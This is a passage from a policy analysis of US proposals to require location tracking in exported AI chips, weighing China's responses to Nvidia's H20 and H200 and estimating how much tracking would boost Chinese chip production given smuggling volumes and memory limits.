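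BIS chose the 18 dropped categories based on how useful each product was to the military, how much of it American companies exported, and whether China could buy it elsewhere. Importers of the dropped goods may therefore have differed from other importers in ways that also affected their research. When the researchers matched companies more closely on size, growth and earlier research, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

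Recent evidence is more mixed. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) found that being added to the Entity List raised both patents and research spending among companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022. But *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) matched manufacturing and information technology companies on the list with similar companies not on it from 2015 to 2022, and found no significant change in research spending.

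Hayakawa and Yang have a plausible explanation for part of the disagreement. Several earlier studies measured research spending as a proportion of a company's assets, and listed companies' assets fell. If a company spends 10 million yuan on research and its assets shrink from 100 million to 80 million, the ratio rises from 10% to 12.5% without any new research. Absolute spending is the better measure of effort, which favours Hayakawa and Yang's finding of no significant change. But that finding can also mean that the effect varied too much to detect, and their data end only weeks after the controls of October 2022.

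Huawei, the company that matters most to China's AI chip supply, may have done much more research in response to sanctions even if the typical listed company did no extra. It raised its research spending from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018, the year before the US put it on the Entity List, to 161.5 billion in 2022, even though its sales suffered. But its research budget had already grown by 70% between 2015 and 2018, so the sanctions can't explain all of the later increase.

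### Whether one more measure still adds pressure

People who expect location tracking to add little to the push towards Chinese chips often assume that once Washington has barred the best American chips, a Chinese company already has nearly all the reason it will ever have to look for a substitute. Critics of tracking can answer that every new measure makes buyers expect another, so even a mild one may push them further.

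New American rules can keep changing Chinese buyers' expectations, but they change behaviour less as losing access to American chips comes to seem certain. Suppose that loss would cost a Chinese cloud company 100 million yuan, and the company sees a 20% chance of it within five years. It should be willing to spend up to 20 million yuan on adapting its software to Huawei's processors. If a new rule raises the chance to 40%, that sum doubles to 40 million. If the company already put the chance at 90%, a rule that raises it to 95% adds only 5 million yuan to the 90 million it would spend anyway.

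Chinese buyers who have lost confidence in their access to American chips can also regain some of it. When Washington licensed the H200 after restricting the weaker H20, Chinese companies had some reason to think their access might improve. A tracking mandate could then have damaged their confidence more than it could have a few months earlier.

Some evidence suggests that companies respond to controls they only expect. Crosignani and colleagues found that after Washington listed a Chinese company, its American suppliers ended 50% to 75% more relationships with other, unlisted Chinese customers. They also formed fewer new ones. The paper's text puts that fall at 60% to 68%, but its coefficients imply about 40%. The researchers think the listing may have been a "wake-up call" about future controls.

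Another explanation they offer is that suppliers feared unlisted customers would pass goods on to listed ones, exposing the suppliers to prosecution. If that was the main reason, reliable tracking could make American suppliers more willing to deal with honest Chinese customers. The results don't show which motive mattered more, and they describe how sellers behaved, while the dispute over tracking is about buyers.

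Hayakawa and Yang found that listed companies whose suppliers could still get licences case by case built up larger inventories, probably in preparation for stricter rules. Stockpiling usually means buying more foreign goods now. If Chinese companies expected the Chip Security Act to lead to operating licences or remote controls, some might hurry to buy untracked American chips before it took effect. That would delay their switch to Huawei, at least until the stock ran out.

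Nvidia's market share fell about two and a half times as fast after the first half of 2025 as before it. This is evidence against a simple version of saturation, in which the first ban used up Chinese buyers' incentive to switch and later restrictions should have made little difference. Repeated warnings could explain the faster fall, but IDC's account better fits a more direct explanation, that the later restrictions took away chips Chinese companies were still buying in large numbers.

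On this evidence, how far buyers shift to Chinese chips depends mostly on how many usable American chips a measure removes from the market. A location check on a lawful sale removes none, so it should affect purchases much less than the H20 restriction did. Tracking that stopped most smuggling would remove perhaps 140,000 chips a year if smuggling had continued at its estimated 2024 level. That is about 3% to 4% of the 4 million AI chips that suppliers shipped in China in 2025, though a larger share of the computing power.

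Chan's account suggests that much of the move to Chinese hardware had begun under the export controls, so less of it could be due to tracking. Expectations could still affect which chips developers write their software for. Any further effect would take several years to appear in shipment figures, but it could appear much sooner in the number of AI programs that Chinese companies write first for Huawei's chips.

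## Whether Beijing's moves against Nvidia chips were responses to tracking

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), questioned Nvidia about whether anyone could track its H20 chips or shut them down remotely. Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act less than three months earlier, and the CAC's public notice mentioned American tracking proposals. This is the best evidence for critics who say tracking gives Beijing a reason to push companies towards Chinese chips. But Chinese officials were already discouraging H20 purchases in September 2024, before the bill existed. In 2026, Chinese companies bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H20.

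### The dispute over backdoors in the H20

In its notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC gave two grounds: American lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down was already mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors (hidden ways of controlling a device) and to submit documents. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) took the remark about lawmakers as a reference to the Chip Security Act.

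Neither ground was evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor. A company can have a mature technology without putting it in a particular product, and a bill in Congress does not change chips already on sale.

The meeting also had little legal force. Geopolitechs explains that Chinese law doesn't normally treat such a summons as a penalty, and that Nvidia risked a fine of at most 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious, but the CAC did not open one when it summoned Nvidia. In 2023 the CAC took less than two months to fail the American memory chipmaker Micron in such a review, and some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products. This also shows that Beijing was willing to act against an American chipmaker on security grounds two years before the first tracking bill.

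Nvidia denied the accusation the same evening. The next day, according to Jiang (2025), an opinion piece in the Communist Party's People's Daily urged the company to provide "convincing proof of security". Nvidia published a longer denial the following week.

The complaints then spread beyond security. Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025) describes an article that called the H20 unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment. The article was by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The last two complaints would have applied even if nobody could track the chip.

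Chinese suspicions had some basis, however. Schneider and Zhang, in *H20 Hate From Official China*, cite a Reuters report from 13 August that American officials had secretly put tracking devices into some high-end chips to build smuggling cases. The officials didn't need a tracking mandate to do this, so Chinese buyers have reason to fear covert tracking whether or not Congress passes the Chip Security Act. The Act should therefore add less to that fear than it would if covert tracking had never been reported.

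The timing of the summons fits a response to either the tracking plans or the H20's return to the market. About a week earlier, the White House had published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips. The Daily Star's *China's Nvidia pushback is only just beginning* says the plan prompted the summons. But Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, points out that Washington had reversed its ban on H20 sales two weeks before the summons. While the ban was in force, from April to July, Beijing had little reason to warn companies off a chip they couldn't lawfully buy.

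China's Ministry of State Security had issued its own warning about foreign chips in July, before the Action Plan. Schneider and Zhang date it to the 15th and Geopolitechs to the 21st. The ministry said foreign manufacturers might remotely switch on cameras or collect data, and suggested that people in key confidential posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Location tracking was therefore only one part of a wider distrust of foreign technology.

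### How the purchase guidance changed

Chinese officials were already trying to reduce purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip eight months before the first tracking bill. *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar* (Meyer, 2024) relays a September 2024 Bloomberg report that regulators had advised AI companies against buying the chip. *China's tech ministry quietly urges companies to ditch Nvidia AI chips* (The Decoder) describes this advice as non-binding "window guidance" from several agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The agencies wanted to raise the market share of companies such as Huawei and Cambricon and to prepare for further American restrictions.

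In early 2025, the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, was using energy efficiency standards for the same purpose. It advised companies such as Alibaba and Tencent not to buy Nvidia chips that failed them, according to Quartz. But it had not yet strictly enforced the standards, and Chinese technology companies reportedly ordered more H20 chips after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model that January.

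Tracking therefore did not start Beijing's campaign against the H20. But companies could largely ignore the early guidance, which Beijing later made much stricter.

In the next round, in July and August 2025, Chinese authorities sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, and it was not an outright ban. In some of the letters, officials asked companies why they bought H20s instead of local chips, whether they needed to, and whether they had found any security problems. Bloomberg attributed Beijing's stance to fear that Nvidia chips could have location-tracking and remote shutdown capabilities, and to a wish to build up the domestic industry.

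Beijing soon went further. In August, people familiar with the matter told the South China Morning Post that publicly owned computing hubs had to buy more than half their chips from domestic producers (*China mandates more domestic AI chips for data centres*, 2025). The newspaper traced this quota to guidelines from March 2024, fourteen months before the tracking bill. In September, the CAC told companies such as ByteDance and Baidu to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip, according to a Financial Times report cited in Gordon's *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (2025). Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025) describes the same order as a ban on buying Nvidia's AI chips.

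New guidance also excluded foreign AI chips, including the H20, from state data-centre projects, according to a wire report republished by LexisNexis. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (November 2025) reported that subsidies were cutting energy bills by up to half for some large data centres that used domestic chips.

The subsidies cast doubt on the environmental complaint. Officials had objected to the H20 because it was inefficient, but local governments were now paying companies to use domestic chips that needed more electricity than the Nvidia chips Beijing had banned. The two policies don't strictly contradict each other, because the H20 was deliberately weakened and may be less efficient than those other Nvidia chips. Even so, saving energy was evidently not the main aim, and officials may also have had other motives when they cited security.

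### What each explanation would lead one to expect

Five explanations could account for the tighter guidance after May 2025, and each implies a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Fear of tracking | Restrictions follow tracking proposals, fall hardest on sensitive users, and tighten as tracking becomes real |
| Anger at American officials | Restrictions tighten suddenly after an offensive remark, then ease |
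| Bargaining | Pressure rises before trade talks and eases after a deal |
| Growing domestic supply | Restrictions expand as Huawei makes more chips, but leave room for foreign chips it can't replace |
| Continuation of earlier policy | The same agencies use similar methods before and after the tracking bill |

The notices of summer 2025 fit a fear of tracking fairly well. The guidance was strictest for government and security work, and a remote shutdown would do more harm in a defence ministry than at a video-streaming company. But Bloomberg notes that Beijing had earlier restricted Tesla cars and Apple iPhones in sensitive places, so a general distrust of American products would have led to much the same guidance.

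The quota for computing hubs looks less like a response to tracking. A public hub that needs 1,000 chips can meet the quota by buying 501 from Chinese makers and 499 from Nvidia. If Washington could disable the Nvidia chips, the hub would lose about half its processors. Officials who took that danger seriously would want far fewer foreign chips in public facilities. The quota is much better suited to guaranteeing orders for Chinese companies.

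Anger at American officials probably had some influence. In a television interview in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Washington wanted China to keep using America's fourth-best AI chip. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese regulators found some of his remarks insulting. The CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry then together pushed harder for domestic chips. But according to Fudzilla, a source close to the regulators said that his speech had given them "one more reason" to do so, which means they already had others. His remarks also can't explain guidance from September 2024.

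Tracking may have worked in the same way. If officials already wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, the Chip Security Act could have made them press harder or act sooner. In that case, treating tracking as either a cause or a pretext would miss part of its effect, because officials can use a convenient argument to persuade reluctant companies without fully believing it.

Schneider and Zhang suggest that China's security agencies truly distrusted foreign chips, while the economic ministries saw a chance to create demand for Huawei and perhaps to make Nvidia lower its prices. They add that diplomats could use public criticism of the H20 to avoid treating its return as an American concession that China had to reciprocate. If the economic ministries needed the security agencies' backing to get strict guidance approved, tracking could have made the difference. But there is no direct evidence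 of how the agencies decided.

The timing gives the bargaining explanation some support, because the summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm. American officials had claimed that the H20's return was part of a deal over Chinese rare-earth minerals, while Beijing publicly indicated it was not. But if Beijing had mainly wanted to bargain, it should have eased off once the two sides reached a trade truce that autumn. Instead, in November, local governments were still subsidizing companies that had switched to domestic chips.

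The supply of domestic chips best explains Beijing's moves. Bloomberg quotes Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, as saying that Beijing seemed to be creating a captive market large enough to absorb Huawei's supply while letting companies buy H20s to meet the rest of their needs. That would explain both the quotas and the lack of an outright ban in August. Chinese companies still needed the H20 for inference, which means running trained models. Biden administration officials had estimated that losing it would make inference three to six times more expensive for them.

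Huawei's chips also had serious limits. DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on them, according to a Financial Times report that Schneider and Zhang cite. Schneider and Zhang predicted that Beijing would relax its stance on Nvidia if relying on Huawei caused Chinese developers to fall far behind. If Beijing were acting out of fear of tracking, there would be no reason to expect this, because a remote shutdown would be just as dangerous when Huawei was short of chips.

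There is little direct evidence of how the dispute affected buyers. Chinascope reported that Ding Ming, an executive at a medical AI company, said his firm was testing domestic chips more intensively. That is consistent with tracking having some effect, but one executive's remark is little evidence of how many chips any company bought. A Chinese data-centre operator told the Financial Times that buying H20s when domestic alternatives existed had become "politically incorrect". This operator seems to have worried more about Beijing's disapproval than about anything in the chips.

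### The H200 as a test

Sales of the H200 in 2026 are a better test, because tracking was much closer to happening when Chinese buyers and officials had to decide about these American chips. Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow the exports. The same week, news emerged that Nvidia had developed software to estimate where its chips were. TRT World noted that the CAC had questioned Nvidia over such features, and that analysts doubted Beijing would let companies buy the H200.

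Beijing reportedly approved some purchases in January 2026. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper-generation data-centre products to China in the three months to October, according to Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). Hopper includes both the H20 and the H200. The products were data-centre processors, which the Chip Security Act is meant to cover, not gaming chips, although Eastland calls them less advanced chips.

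These purchases were large. Nvidia's revenue from China and Hong Kong in its 2025 financial year was $17.1 billion, according to Quartz, an average of about $4.3 billion a quarter across all products. Hopper sales alone were more than half that average.

By then the Chip Security Act had cleared its House committee, and Nvidia's location software had been public for more than half a year. If the prospect of tracking had made Nvidia chips unacceptable, Chinese companies probably would not have bought so many, and Beijing probably would not have let them. These purchases are strong evidence that talk of tracking is not enough to drive Chinese buyers away.

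Critics can reply that tracking was not mandatory for these chips. The software was optional, so a Chinese company could own an H200 without reporting its location. The sales show that Chinese companies would buy untracked chips from a supplier under pressure to track them, but they might still refuse chips with a compulsory location check.

That reply is fair, but it fits poorly with what the CAC alleged in 2025. The regulator suggested that the H20s already on sale might contain tracking and shutdown features, even without a mandate. Anyone who believed that should have been just as suspicious of the H200, which came from the same company and the same generation. The two could be reconciled if Beijing worried mainly about government and military users and tolerated the chips elsewhere. In that case, its fear of tracking might have little effect on commercial purchases, which make up most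 of the demand for AI chips.

Stockpiling is harder to rule out. Nvidia's data-centre revenue from China was close to zero in August 2026 but reached $2.4 billion for the whole quarter. That quarter began in late July, soon after lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and its two companion bills to the defence bill. Companies that expected to lose access would have hurried to buy, and their purchases would look the same in Nvidia's accounts as those of companies unconcerned about tracking. Delays in licences or import approvals could also have pushed many deliveries into one quarter.

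Stockpiling would not show that buyers feared tracking in particular, because they also faced the AI Overwatch Act and the possibility that Washington would withdraw its licences. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research institute, told Global Times that the United States eases up "for a while, then revokes the licenses". A company worried about that would have reason to buy early even if it didn't mind location checks.

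Prices could separate the two motives if Washington licensed H200s again and the Commerce Department set a date after which the chips had to include location checks. If Chinese companies paid $30,000 for a chip delivered before that date but would pay only $27,000 for the same chip afterwards, with supply and licence terms unchanged, the $3,000 difference would be a fair measure of how much they disliked tracking. If the price stayed the same, distrust would probably have little effect on lawful sales.

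No such comparison is possible yet. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and expected no data-centre computing revenue from the country in the following quarter. Neither Eastland nor Global Times attributes the halt to a lack of Chinese demand. Chen Jing, vice president of a Chinese technology research institute, told Global Times that companies could maintain current operations for six to twelve months with the H20s and H200s they already had. If he is right, a shortage would first affect projects to train new models, and Chinese companies might turn to Huawei in 2027 for lack of Nvidia chips, before any location check took effect.

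### What Chinese officials objected to in 2026

Chinese officials said much less about tracking in 2026, although Congress was closer to requiring it. In July, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, responded to the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence bill. He rejected "negative content about China" in the bill and accused Washington of politicizing trade and technology, Chow reports. He objected to the package as a whole and did not mention location checks or backdoors in his quoted remarks.

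In November, China's foreign and commerce ministries criticized the new American rule on remote access and chip shipments to five countries. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry complaining about "long-arm jurisdiction", the use of American law outside the United States. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from an understanding between the two countries' leaders, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

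These statements are weak evidence about tracking, because they addressed a rule on licences and rented computing power. They do show that Beijing will protest strongly about chip restrictions that don't involve tracking. The ministries also had a reason to sound tough. Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*, points out that Xi Jinping was due to host Trump in Shenzhen within days and that a trade truce was due to expire in January.

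In early December, just after Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds, Jensen Huang told senators that the software would help detect and prevent chip smuggling. This gave Chinese media an obvious opportunity to revive the backdoor accusation, but Global Times (2026) reported his remark without raising any security concern. Sixteen months earlier, state media had attacked the H20 over location features that Nvidia denied the chip had.

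The 2026 statements fit better with a government that objects mainly to losing access to chips and raises tracking when it is useful. If tracking were one of Beijing's main grievances, it should have featured more in July, when the Chip Security Act was one of the three bills at issue. One news report isn't an official position, though, and Beijing had less reason to warn Chinese companies about Nvidia chips once Nvidia had stopped shipping Hopper products to them. Officials may also have concentrated on the measures that would hurt China most.

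Beijing's response to the Commerce Department's draft regulations would be more informative. If the CAC opened a formal security review of chips with mandatory location checks but not of other American chips, tracking would be the most likely cause. A general order to buy fewer foreign chips would be much harder to attribute to tracking.

### What share prices could add

Investors have reacted strongly to China's guidance on chip purchases. Shares in Cambricon and the chipmaker SMIC rose by the daily limit of 20% on 30 September 2024, the first trading day after Bloomberg reported the guidance against buying the H20. Cambricon reached the limit again in August 2025 on news of the notices to companies. Nvidia's shares were down about 3% on the day of the reported purchase ban in September 2025.

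These share price movements show how much investors expected Chinese chipmakers to gain from official pressure, but not what they thought of tracking. They can also overstate the effect of the news. Chinese shares in general were surging on 30 September 2024 after the government announced measures to stimulate the economy, so some of Cambricon's rise that day was unrelated to Nvidia.

An event study could separate the two. It would compare how much a company's shares moved on a given day with the movement expected from the wider market and similar companies. To measure the effect of tracking, researchers would need days when investors learned something new about the Chip Security Act and little else about chip policy. The House committee's vote on 26 March 2026 is a candidate. The announcements of July and December 2026 are poor candidates because they concerned all three bills.

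Investors may have expected the vote, in which case share prices would already have reflected it. Because of the daily limit, researchers would also have to follow large rises over several days.

A small effect on share prices would be very hard to detect. If a chipmaker's shares typically move 4% a day for unrelated reasons and tracking news adds 1%, researchers would need about 64 announcements for the average effect to be twice its standard error. Congress has produced only a handful. Even if Cambricon's shares clearly rose, the cause would be uncertain, because the company would gain both from buyers who distrusted tracked chips and from buyers who could no longer get smuggled ones.

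## How many more Chinese chips tracking could bring about

A rough calculation suggests that, under mid-range assumptions, a tracking mandate would raise Chinese chip output by about 2%. The increase is small mainly because Chinese makers lack the memory to fill extra orders. The calculation uses researchers' estimates of how much computing power smugglers bring into China and how much Chinese makers can produce. Both are measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the on-paper arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100. The calculation can only set limits on the number of extra chips, but share prices and official statements can't show that number at all.

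### How much computing power smugglers bring in

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines an estimate of chips leaving lawful supply chains with an estimate of chips on sale in China.

To estimate how many chips were smuggled into China, Epoch added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged for 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling. Its middle assumption, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter of diversion is discovered. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

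For the second, Epoch multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells. It assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave a median of 700,000.

Both estimates depend on thin evidence. Two cases, involving Super Micro servers and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for 89% of the alleged computing power, and prosecutors have yet to prove most of the allegations in court. If Megaspeed's missing chips turned up in a Malaysian warehouse, Epoch's list would shrink by up to 39%.

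Other researchers' estimates are similar, but they share some assumptions. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch used CNAS's ranges for dealers and their sales. An error in those ranges would affect all three estimates.

Trade records show much less. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes work by C4ADS, an American non-profit that counted only chips named in documents. It traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, and about $8 million bought by Chinese universities and research institutes. Purchases through shell companies were larger. Estimates in the billions therefore depend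 heavily on assumptions about what investigators miss.

Epoch's median estimate of smuggled computing power is 159,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 480,000 (range 189,000 to 1.29 million) for 2025. The number of smuggled chips grew much less, from 169,000 to 280,000. Most of the remaining growth in computing power came from smugglers switching to Blackwell chips, which are about two and a half times as powerful as an H100.

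Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, assumed smugglers would divert 276,000 chips in 2026, or 4% of those American companies planned to make. If all were Blackwells, they would equal about 690,000 H100s. Epoch is unsure whether smuggling kept growing, because investigators had recently broken up several large operations. Expansión also cites a Financial Times report that black-market prices had doubled within months, which could mean that fewer chips were getting through or that more buyers wanted them.

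### Where the rest of China's computing power comes from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China had 2.8 million H100-equivalents of compute in April 2026, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A companion article reached almost the same total by estimating how much compute Chinese AI companies need for their work, although its author admitted to a lot of guessing.

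ServerNews, a Russian technology site relaying the South China Morning Post, reported the IFP's total for October 2026 as 4.6 million. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* gives the institute's figures for the rented and smuggled shares of computing power.

| Source of computing power | ChinaTalk, April 2026 (H100-equivalents) | Share, ChinaTalk | Share, IFP |
|---|---|---|---|
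| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% | 24% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 32% | 54% together with lawful imports |
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 16% | Included above |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% | 22% |

Epoch says smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, well above either share in the table. Epoch's share is higher mostly because it excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Without those chips, the smuggled share is 25% on ChinaTalk's figures and 29% on the IFP's.

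Estimates of remote access are especially uncertain. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's computing power. ChinaTalk's figures imply about 56%.

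The IFP expected China's total to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, with about 65% coming from American-designed chips. It assumed that remote access would keep growing, which the November 2026 rule makes less likely.

### Why Chinese makers can't simply produce more

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure nearly matches IDC's count of Huawei's shipments. Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, and Nvidia's chips are far more powerful. In computing power, Huawei's 2026 output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's would equal 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch's uncertainty range.

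Other estimates are similar or lower. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately assumed very high production, including two million Huawei chips in 2026, and still put Huawei at about 4% of Nvidia that year and 2% in 2027. Feith, writing for the conservative think tank Hudson Institute, cites an IFP estimate of 1% to 2%. Huawei doesn't shrink in these forecasts, but Nvidia grows faster.

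The tightest limit on Huawei is memory. An AI chip can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, so leading designs place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. Epoch estimates that Huawei's chips for 2026 get their memory from four sources:

- 750,000 use slower, non-HBM memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT;
- 430,000 use foreign HBM from a stockpile or from smuggling in 2025;
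- 240,000 use HBM made in China;
- 80,000 use HBM smuggled in 2026.

Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before Washington restricted its sale in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT is expanding quickly and could increase the number of HBM wafers it starts each month from 30,000 at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, but much of that growth would only replace the stockpile. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, Epoch expects it to produce around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, little more than in 2026.

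SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also expected HBM to become Huawei's bottleneck. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts Chinese HBM only one generation behind the best, while Epoch puts it two behind. If Futurum is right, China could make better chips, but not necessarily more of them, since a factory can be able to make modern HBM and still not make enough of it.

Huawei also depends on SMIC to manufacture its processors. Because export controls bar SMIC from the most advanced lithography machines, it has to print fine patterns in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the process TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

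Larger chips are also more likely to contain a defect, so a smaller share of them work. In an example from Epoch, 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, but at the same density of defects only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips would. By the same arithmetic, about 18% of the silicon pieces in Huawei's 2025 chips, which measure roughly 665 square millimetres, would work, and about 35% of those in its 2026 chips, which measure roughly 400. Huawei probably accepted a smaller piece so that SMIC could produce more working ones.

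Huawei may face more competition for SMIC's capacity. The November rule also stopped letting foreign manufacturers certify for themselves that they could make advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites a report that TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance and Baidu. If ByteDance and Baidu need a Chinese manufacturer instead, Huawei could find it harder to expand.

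### A worked estimate

The extra domestic output in a year is the product of four terms:

**Extra output = diverted computing power × share that tracking stops × share of the loss that buyers want to replace with Chinese chips × share of that demand that makers can fill**

Only the first has a published estimate, so the other three are assumptions. "Fill" here means making additional chips. If Huawei sells a chip to a customer who used to buy smuggled chips instead of to Alibaba, Chinese output hasn't changed.

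The high assumption is that tracking stops 80% of smuggling. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about that much after Malaysia began requiring export permits. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries, so smuggling probably fell by less. The low assumption is 20%, in case Commerce settles for occasional audits or smugglers keep their chips offline.

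Buyers who lose smuggled chips also have options besides Huawei. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and graphics cards in 2026 to use for AI. These cards fall just below the limits in the export rules. Other buyers might rent chips or do without.

Chinese chipmakers can probably fill only a small share of demand while HBM is scarce, because Huawei can't turn extra orders into chips without it. The share is unlikely to be zero, since Huawei could make more of the model that uses slower memory.

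For comparison, total Chinese output in 2026 would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. This assumes that Huawei's 880,000 make up 80% of domestic AI computing power, the share Epoch attributes to it.

| | Low | Middle | High | Extra output if only this term changes from the middle case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted per year (Epoch, 2025) | 189,000 | 480,000 | 1,290,000 | 9,450 to 64,500 |
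| Share that tracking stops (assumed) | 20% | 50% | 80% | 9,600 to 38,400 |
| Share buyers want to replace with Chinese chips (assumed) | 25% | 50% | 75% | 12,000 to 36,000 |
| Share of that demand makers can fill (assumed) | 5% | 20% | 50% | 6,000 to 60,000 |
| **Extra domestic output** | **about 500** | **24,000** | **387,000** | |
| **Compared with 2026 output** | **0.04%** | **2.2%** | **35%** | |

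In the middle case, tracking stops 240,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips. Buyers try to replace 120,000 of them with Chinese chips, but Chinese chipmakers produce only 24,000 extra, about eight days' output at the 2026 rate.

The high case adds 387,000 H100-equivalents, or about four months' output, which is hard to believe in the near term. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, its most capable chip for 2026, has about half the speed of an H100, so Huawei would need about 770,000 more of them. China can make enough HBM for only 240,000 in 2026. Huawei would have to rely mostly on slower memory, and SMIC would have to find the capacity to make the extra processors.

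The share of demand that Chinese makers can fill matters most. The result changes tenfold across the range assumed for this share, compared with about sevenfold for the amount of diversion. That comparison depends partly on the ranges chosen, but the share also limits how much the other terms can affect the result. Makers' spare capacity is limited by silicon and memory, so it doesn't grow when more customers order chips. If Chinese factories could produce only 20,000 more H100-equivalents next year, tracking couldn't add more than that, even if it stopped all smuggling.

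All of this substitution is additional only relative to export controls as they are actually enforced. The calculation also leaves out distrust of lawful American chips, which could matter more if Washington reopened the market. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports a Council on Foreign Relations scenario in which Nvidia exports three million H200s to China in a year. If fear of location checks led buyers to refuse 5% of those chips, they would need to replace about 150,000 H100-equivalents, counting each H200 as roughly one. That is more than the 120,000 in the middle case.

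### Investment and software

An order that Huawei can't fill this year may still help pay for a factory that can fill it later. Epoch assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT. At that price, the 120,000 H100-equivalents of new demand in the middle case would be worth about $4.8 billion, of which makers would fill less than $1 billion at first. The unfilled orders would give them more power to raise prices and a stronger case when they ask banks or the Big Fund for money.

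But Chinese chipmakers already had enough customers and money. Huawei had large orders for its AI chips, and it spends more than $27 billion a year on research and development across its businesses, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Its suppliers lack advanced equipment and the time to learn how to use it. Extra orders should therefore matter more after 2028, when the memory maker CXMT expects to have expanded and memory may no longer be the tightest limit on production. The basic tracking requirement would take effect around the end of 2027, so Chinese chipmakers could be better able to fill extra orders in its later years.

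If tracking made processors harder to smuggle, some smugglers might instead bring Huawei separate stacks of memory (HBM), which the Chip Security Act does not cover. In Epoch's model, if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers could supply to it in 2028, its output that year would rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents to 11 million. Epoch considers a flow of that size implausible, since it would cost over $40 billion, but a much smaller flow could still add more Chinese chips than the middle case does.

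The shift of software to Chinese chips is harder to quantify and may last longer. Developers write most AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chip software as buggy, poorly documented and unstable. It predicts that, for at least the next few years, Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

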